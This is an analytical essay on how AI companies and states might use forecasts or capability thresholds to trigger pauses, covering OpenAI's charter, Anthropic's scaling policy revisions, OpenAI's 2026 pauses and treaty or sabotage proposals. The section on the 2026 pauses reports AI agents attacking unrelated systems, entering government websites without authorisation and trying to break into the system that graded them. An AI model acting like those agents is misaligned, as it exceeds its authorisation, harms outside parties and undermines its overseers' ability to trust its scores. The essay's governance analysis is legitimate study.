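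A good calibration record does not rule this out. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who goes by the latest signal alone. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each day brings a signal that is right three times in four. The forecaster says 75 percent after a favourable signal and 25 percent after an unfavourable one. He is calibrated, since the event happens in 75 percent of the cases where he says 75. But a favourable signal will eventually turn up, so a 75 percent trigger always goes off. Half of its alarms are false, while his record would lead one to expect a quarter.

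Because the test can be used before outcomes are known, people could apply it to AGI forecasts, whose calibration nobody can yet check. But a single forecast that started at 50 percent would have to move by ten points roughly 200 times before Augenblick and Rabin's proven limit ruled out a sound forecaster with 95 percent confidence, so the test works better on many forecasts by the same person.

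The same person can make both kinds of error. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, from an experiment and from betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news sees a lot of weak evidence, such as one more benchmark result. If the finding carries over, a trigger tied to that person's forecast could go off too easily in ordinary months and too slowly when something important happens.

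Market prices may show less excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin found that prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 4.6 percent too much during sports matches, and 1.2 percent too much once they removed very small trades. But a match is over in hours. Aldous points out that when an event is distant, a trader who is certain it won't happen may still refuse to sell a contract at 3, because the market requires a deposit of 97 until the question is settled. Low prices on long-dated contracts therefore overstate the probability. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contracts on the American prediction market Kalshi and found that cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even. A trigger set at a market price of 5 or 10 percent would probably go off too often.

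### Acting on the highest reading

Even an unbiased forecaster makes errors. Suppose the true probability, the one a perfect reading of the evidence would give, stays at 30 percent. A forecaster estimates it afresh each month, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each estimate has a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding 50 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 50 percent over 30 months is about half. Someone who had promised to act the first time this happened would then have to act, even though the true probability had not changed.

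Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions. A firm that estimates the value of several projects and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if its estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is likely to have a large positive error. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, when the projects are equally good, the highest of three estimates is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 30 by about 2. In the monthly example, 2 standard deviations is 20 points, so the peak of 30 readings would average about 50 percent.

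People overvalue an option whenever they pick it because its estimate exceeds a threshold, even if they are not looking for the highest estimate. Marks (2013) calls this the "satisficer's curse", and a forecast trigger selects in the same way.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what is typical before acting on it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, identifies this technique as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If true probabilities for questions of this kind average 30 percent and vary by about 10 points, and estimates have errors of the same size, an estimate of 50 percent justifies a belief of only 40 percent. The estimate would have to be 70 percent for the adjusted probability to reach 50 percent. For AI, it is hard to know what is typical because there are few comparable questions to average over.

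### When any one of several actors can decide

The same selection occurs across people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members want what is best for the group, the step is too likely to happen when each acts on a private estimate of its value, because the member with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone.

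If one actor has a chance x of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of N independent actors makes it is

1 − (1 − x)^N

In the monthly example, with a true probability of 30 percent, errors of 10 points and a threshold of 50 percent, one actor crosses wrongly 2.3 percent of the time. With ten actors, the chance that at least one crosses wrongly is about 21 percent. That chance rises to 62 percent if the errors are 15 points and falls to 0.03 percent if they are 5 points.

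The chance that at least one of the ten forecasters acts wrongly also depends on how independent their errors are. People who forecast AI read much of the same evidence and one another's work, so they probably share some errors. If all ten made the same error, the chance would go back to 2.3 percent, but whenever one acted wrongly, all ten would.

The harm from the unilateralist's curse also depends on the action. When ten employees each decide whether to resign, one mistaken resignation mainly harms the person who resigned, whereas a mistaken strike on a data centre by one of ten governments affects everybody. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when the action is irreversible.

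In one of their examples, the physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a forecast. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which by this account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but he could not take back what he had told people.

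Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The actors can share their data and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but it often doesn't, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share. Each actor can also become more cautious by asking what the estimate should be if everyone else has considered the question and decided against acting. Or they can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote.

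Extra caution has little downside in the example. If each of the ten actors raises the threshold from 50 to 58 percent, the chance that any of them crosses wrongly falls from 21 percent to about 2.5 percent. If the true probability were 55 percent, at least one of the ten would still cross 58 percent about 99 percent of the time. A majority vote would almost eliminate false crossings if the errors were independent. Requiring just two independent forecasters to agree would cut the chance to 0.05 percent.

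The main objection is that deference can stop people from acting when they should. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it wrong, and a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites, in support of this objection, their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra unilateralism did good.

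On that reply, how much actors should defer to one another depends on which way the group already leans. If AI companies hold back because acting would cost them money, asking each one to wait for the others would lengthen the delay. The case for deference is stronger when some actor is already eager to take a drastic step.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the least worried actor then decides. Suppose the true probability is 70 percent and ten companies will pause only if all their estimates exceed 50. With independent errors of 10 points, at least one company has a 21 percent chance of blocking the pause. A majority vote avoids both extremes because the outcome depends on the middle estimates, but it works only among actors who will accept the result. Consensus worked similarly among American microbiologists in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research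 until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with a hypothetical vote among five nations on a geoengineering project, where one nation intends to go ahead whatever the others decide.

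## Commitments made by AI companies and what became of them

AI companies have mostly made their promises individually, without an agreement that binds their competitors, so each promise requires some assumption about what competitors will do. OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's current safety policy both depend on how soon a rival will succeed. OpenAI's charter obliges it to stop if a careful rival is close to success, while Anthropic promises to delay on its own only if no rival is close. The pauses in 2026 followed test results and security incidents.

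### OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI's charter, including its promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it, survived an attempt to change who controls the company. In December 2024 OpenAI, then a business run by a nonprofit, proposed to reduce the nonprofit to a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, insisted on changes, and the parties settled in October 2025. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained the terms in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded the following month. The nonprofit's mission now takes legal priority over profit on questions of safety and security. A four-member committee of its board can halt the release of a model, and the attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement.

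The clause would be hard to enforce, although 80,000 Hours describes it as binding. The main concessions concern releases, board seats and oversight, and none of them specifies who decides whether a rival's chance of success has passed 50 percent. The wording is also loose, since OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance. A rival would have to negotiate the specific terms with OpenAI, which would be the company giving way.

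In March 2026 Martin Lumiste argued that the timelines of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the condition that triggers the clause in the company's charter. The next month OpenAI published principles that omit the clause. It did not withdraw the charter, though, and the clause was still on its website in mid-August.

Whether Lumiste is right depends on which forecast the charter calls for. Altman's timelines are about when AGI will arrive, but the clause applies when one rival project comes close to building AGI "before we do". Suppose OpenAI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, with a 40 percent chance that OpenAI is first and a 20 percent chance for each of two rivals. Neither rival has a better-than-even chance of being first, so OpenAI could expect AGI very soon and still keep competing.

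But the sample condition mentions only "success in the next two years", which could mean building AGI at all, even if another company builds it first. If the three companies are about level, each might have a 60 percent chance of building it in that time. An argument from Altman's timelines then works, because a short timeline for OpenAI implies a short one for any rival keeping pace. However, it works for both rivals at once, and the charter gives no way to choose which of them OpenAI should assist.

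"Value-aligned" is just as open, since the charter doesn't explain whose values count or who would check. By September 2026, Anthropic was a plausible candidate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as beating OpenAI at its own game, and noted that Altman had responded favourably to a safety proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. If so, OpenAI presumably thought some rivals were at least somewhat safety-conscious. But a joint pause that leaves every company in business is a smaller commitment than the clause, which would require OpenAI to stop competing.

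### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI made another promise that depended on AGI, this time in a commercial contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology, but its commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes in the clause's wording.

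The trigger was an event, so nobody needed to assign it a probability, but the two companies still had to agree on how to recognise it. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition again required a forecast, because someone would have to judge, before a system had earned that much, whether it could.

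In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would now last until 2032, even after AGI. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods, but that access would end after 2030 anyway.

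In the last change, on 27 April 2026, Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

Two companies with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake tried a definition based on profit, then a panel, and then settled on calendar dates. The stop-and-assist clause still relies on the 2018 definition. It is also harder to apply than the contract was, because OpenAI must recognise that a rival is two years away from building AGI.

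### If-then commitments

Anthropic avoided forecasts of AGI and made its promises depend on what its own models could do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are.

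In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model may offer it only in ways that stop determined users from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If the developer can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expected that in practice this would mean pausing development once a model came near the tripwire.

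People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment when a capability triggers it. Those who expect the capability soon also expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to do little more than testing. A forecast trigger would require them to agree on a probability first.

If-then commitments still involve some forecasting. The most direct test of the tripwire would be to ask novices to build a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so developers use easier ones and act when a model seems to be getting close, which requires them to estimate how close it is. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. It had relied on observation and "rough predictions" because its methods could not predict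 the margin with confidence.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

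The promise had a narrow exception from the start. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protections, so the pause promise now depended partly on a forecast about competitors. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would also have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

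In May 2025, when the first important threshold came into question, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. The company could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that its models could give dangerous help. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that more than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He believes the policy led the company to build stronger defences against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, than it would have built otherwise.

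The same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. According to Anthropic's version history, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the commitment easier to meet just as it was coming due.

The next threshold, a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic, caused more difficulty. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and the assessment "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models of this kind. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with a version that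 dropped the threshold. The only remaining threshold for automated research was the more demanding one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

### What replaced the pause promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. The stronger measures that would once have been a condition for continuing are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot follow unilaterally. The company will publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report in which it weighs the dangers of its models against their benefits.

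Anthropic's policy still contains a promise to delay, in an appendix about competitors. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the same threshold of two years of AI progress in one year. The table shows when the promise applies. Its last row follows from the other two and is not stated in the policy.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
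| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| Some competitor has such a model or soon will, and cannot make the argument | No promise to delay |

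One careless competitor near the frontier is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises. This appendix works much like the rule described in the previous section, which requires everyone to agree and so lets the least worried actor decide.

The forecast in the first row has no number or date, so "soon" could mean three months or two years. The standard of proof is high, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. If it put the chance of a competitor succeeding soon at 30 percent, it would more likely than not be alone in the lead, but it could hardly claim clear evidence of that and would not have to delay. Under the old policy, by contrast, uncertainty was a reason for caution, and doubts about bioweapons were enough to activate ASL-3.

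The first row may also be hard to satisfy. By September 2026, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. If several companies have reached that stage, any of them might soon have a highly capable model.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix reflect different ideas about what makes a race dangerous. OpenAI was worried that competition would leave no time for precautions, which is a reason for one competitor to drop out. Anthropic is worried about which developers would remain in the race if it stopped. Neither company promises to stop for a reckless rival. If the rival is careful, OpenAI's charter requires it to stop and help, while Anthropic could continue as long as it matched the rival's safety.

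Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026 but did not restore the old promise. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

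### The argument over whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main defence is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

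Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so crossing one did not persuade governments or competitors to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

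Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, said the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then except to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. This forecast led Anthropic to change its promise by removing the trigger it expected models to reach.

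Williams and Freund describe the resulting complaint that Anthropic had let people believe the pause promise was binding, and that those people now have less reason to believe its new promises. They also object that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on would attract much less attention. They add that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. And if the problem is one of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is.

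Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but later more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the false impression. He says the aims of such policies were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to test rules that governments could adopt later, and to build agreement about the risks. He denies that a pause by one company was ever a main aim. He worked on the idea with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the first public description of it already included an escape clause for cases where reckless developers kept going.

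He also doubts that a lone pause would have had the effect critics hope for. He thinks there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and that a company that stopped then would seem to be raising a false alarm. He does not accept the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, because he says some companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also reports that the old promise put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because an unwelcome finding could have forced the company to stop.

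The escape clause is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke the letter of its promise, but a weaker one to the charge that people lost something useful. Under METR's original description, a company that used the clause would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic avoided having to give that warning by rewriting the policy early. Karnofsky replies that the announcement would have achieved nothing, and that other companies would have learned they could drop their promises as soon as those became inconvenient. No company has tested his claim by using such a clause, and he is defending a decision he helped to make.

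### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Karnofsky also predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI provided the most relevant test of that prediction.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model with a "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The wording Karnofsky quoted in 2024 was stricter because it allowed further development only of models that scored "High" or below with safeguards in place.

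The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. In 2026, OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act and uses the law's compute thresholds.

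According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also set thresholds by capability. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", so it did not commit to pausing. It would also decide case by case which safeguards each capability required.

None of these thresholds is a probability that AGI or a catastrophe will arrive by some date, but probability still matters when a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

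### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work four times between August and October 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed development of Astra, an unreleased model, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements | Test results that could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| 18 August | Announced a pause of its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra |
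| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Security concerns among its researchers |

OpenAI's framework defines critical cyber capability as including the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not established that its Astra model could do this, but Astra did well enough in tests that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the possibility. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

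The second followed a test and an incident. A group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their work, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research. The paused run used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework.

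The September pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives its dates and traces it to the research model's internet access. Beaumont (2026) wrote at the time, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions and that some had entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. When training restarted, the models had no live internet access.

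Beaumont also reported the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

In each case, OpenAI cited something it had already observed, rather than a forecast of AGI or a probability of catastrophe that had passed a set level. It mentioned the speed of its own research, so expectations about the future probably made it more cautious, but they did not determine when it acted.

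"Cannot rule out" implies a low, unstated probability threshold. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability can't rule it out. OpenAI therefore acted on much weaker evidence than its charter's better-than-even threshold would require. This makes sense under the cost-loss rule, because a short pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race.

These pauses count against Karnofsky's prediction, but not by much. OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors, and in August it did so because its own policy required it. Yet it had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after it announced the slowdown, and the broader pause lasted less than two weeks. Karnofsky's claim was about slowing "by a significant amount", and he had in mind safeguards that might take years to build. OpenAI has not yet faced a pause of that length.

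Other pressures may have made slowing down easier. Siddiqui mentions resignations and public warnings by former researchers. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Outsiders did not see the company's deliberations, so it is hard to tell how much each pressure mattered.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September after that month's pause had begun, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The default would then be to stop a run unless the developer could justify continuing it. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous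 for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

### Proposals to slow down together

Before these pauses, in June 2026, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to check that they had. These conditions depend on what other companies do, not on how likely a catastrophe is.

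In September Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which AI improves. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought every leading company should treat as its own.

His plan has three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents
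- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones

Anthropic immediately committed to the plan's first step. The second and third depend on other companies and governments. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the plan does not make any step conditional on a forecast reaching a stated probability.

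Amodei's reasoning includes forecasts. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability for this. He also thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal much about the risks of stronger ones. This resembles Bostrom's argument that a delay is most useful when researchers have an advanced system to study.

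Karpf objects that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei writes that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That makes companies more likely to join the plan, but it also gives the leading company a reason to favour it. Outside evaluators would help answer the objection if they could report freely, because the public would not have to take Anthropic's word for its own conduct.

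OpenAI took a similar position in a policy statement the same month. It promised to work with other companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI thus left the trigger to be decided with others. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) again listed OpenAI among those who want to control the pace, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

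In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. A speed limit responds to how fast AI is advancing, which companies can at least try to measure, so it doesn't require agreement on when AGI will arrive.

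The essay also contains a much more drastic promise, in brackets. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The action is clear, and Anthropic would be the judge. But the promise includes no date or probability, and "possible" is a very low standard. Someone who thought there was only a 20 percent chance of building AI safely could still call it possible, and the promise would not require them to stop.

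## Triggers proposed for states and the record of preventive strikes

Amodei's promise to stop would bind only Anthropic. A government can halt every developer within its borders, and the most powerful governments could sabotage or bomb a data centre in another country. Researchers have proposed triggers for both kinds of action. States have acted on forecasts of dangerous technology before, by attacking countries they expected to build nuclear weapons.

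### Three proposals

In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, Otto Barten (2024) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory wants states to agree now on a halt that would begin once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that is about to gain dominance through AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would immediately stop the most advanced AI development and let members use force against violators.

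| Proposed action | What sets it off | Who judges | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barten: halt unsafe training | AI gets "too close to loss of control" | Government AI safety institutes | None for the halt; 0.002% a year for exemptions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: sabotage | A rival believes a project poses an unacceptable risk | Each rival for itself | None |
| Scher and colleagues: ban large training runs | The treaty takes effect | The members, led by the United States and China | 10% chance of extinction, as a reason to sign |
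| Scher and colleagues: use force | "Credible evidence" of forbidden development | Any member, with a review by the United States and China | None |

Barten's treaty is an if-then commitment for states. He thinks an immediate pause is politically unrealistic because AGI may be far off. But he also thinks one breakthrough could bring it within months, so he wants the rules ready beforehand. He would let the safety institutes decide how close is too close, since they know how to test models and don't belong to AI companies. A reader of the forum version objected that this left the crucial detail to somebody else. Barten agreed that others would have to decide when to pause, and changed the title, which had promised a solution.

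The treaty contains one probability threshold. A company could continue to develop general AI after the halt began if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which Barten describes as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers can estimate this risk because they have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control, so a regulator could not check a company's estimate. It would probably refuse every application if it were strict, and otherwise would have to accept the estimate unchecked.

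*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes testing models trained with more than a set amount of computation and requiring member states to pause any model that the institutes judge to pose an unacceptable risk. But the tests are weak evidence for a halt. The paper cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti recommends tests whose results would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.

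Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a conditional halt would work, because states want some of the capabilities that would trigger it and can't easily check whether their rivals have stopped. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain states instead. A threatened state could begin with spying and covert interference and escalate to attacks on data centres. They deny advocating such attacks and present MAIM as a description of how states would behave. The closest they come to a numerical threshold is the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, who would accept only about a three-in-a-million risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's limit applied to his own side's project, and it can't be used to determine how sure a state should be before attacking another state's project.

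Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict training before there are signs of danger. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations and require supervision above 10^22. Some models that already existed when they wrote, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, had used more computation than the upper limit allows. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Stopping early is also easier to enforce, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

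Scher and colleagues argue for signing partly because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at about 10 percent, a risk they say no government would accept from anything else. By Jones's calculations, a 10 percent risk would justify a halt if AI brought only wealth, but not if it also doubled life expectancy. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of success over several years and other conditions are met. They do not propose lifting them when the estimated risk falls below a given level.

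The proposed treaty is also meant to reduce the need for forecasts when members consider using force. It would treat any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state would need evidence of a forbidden training run, not an estimate of where the run might lead. Small groups of chips would escape supervision, but the largest permitted group, equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. Members would still need a forecast in one case, because they may also act against someone who "imminently intends" to break the rules and would have to judge that before any forbidden run had begun.

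### How close is a rival?

A state that relies on sabotage has to know when a rival is close to building superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to determine than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better algorithm. Even people with good access to the technology disagree widely, as Greenblatt and Clark did about how soon AI research will be fully automated. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement with less information.

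IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* partly answers this by arguing that China could probably track American projects, because many people work on them and a large project is hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. But a state can know what a project is doing without knowing how soon it will succeed. A spy who copied every document at a leading AI company would still be as uncertain about the timing as the company itself.

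In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, adds that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. He also doubts that the threat to attack would be credible. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after missiles have been launched, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, it would have to start a conflict with a nuclear power over a computer program that might not work.

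An unclear line can encourage a state to attack early, particularly if its chance to attack is disappearing. Suppose a strike would cause a loss of 30 and a rival's success would cause a loss of 100, so that a strike certain to work is worthwhile if the probability of the rival's success is above 30 percent. The rival is moving its computers underground, so a strike next year would avert only half the loss, and the threshold will rise to 60 percent. A state that puts the probability at 40 percent gains 10 on average by striking now and loses 10 by striking next year. It may attack this year because it will not be able to justify attacking later, even if it would prefer to wait for better evidence.

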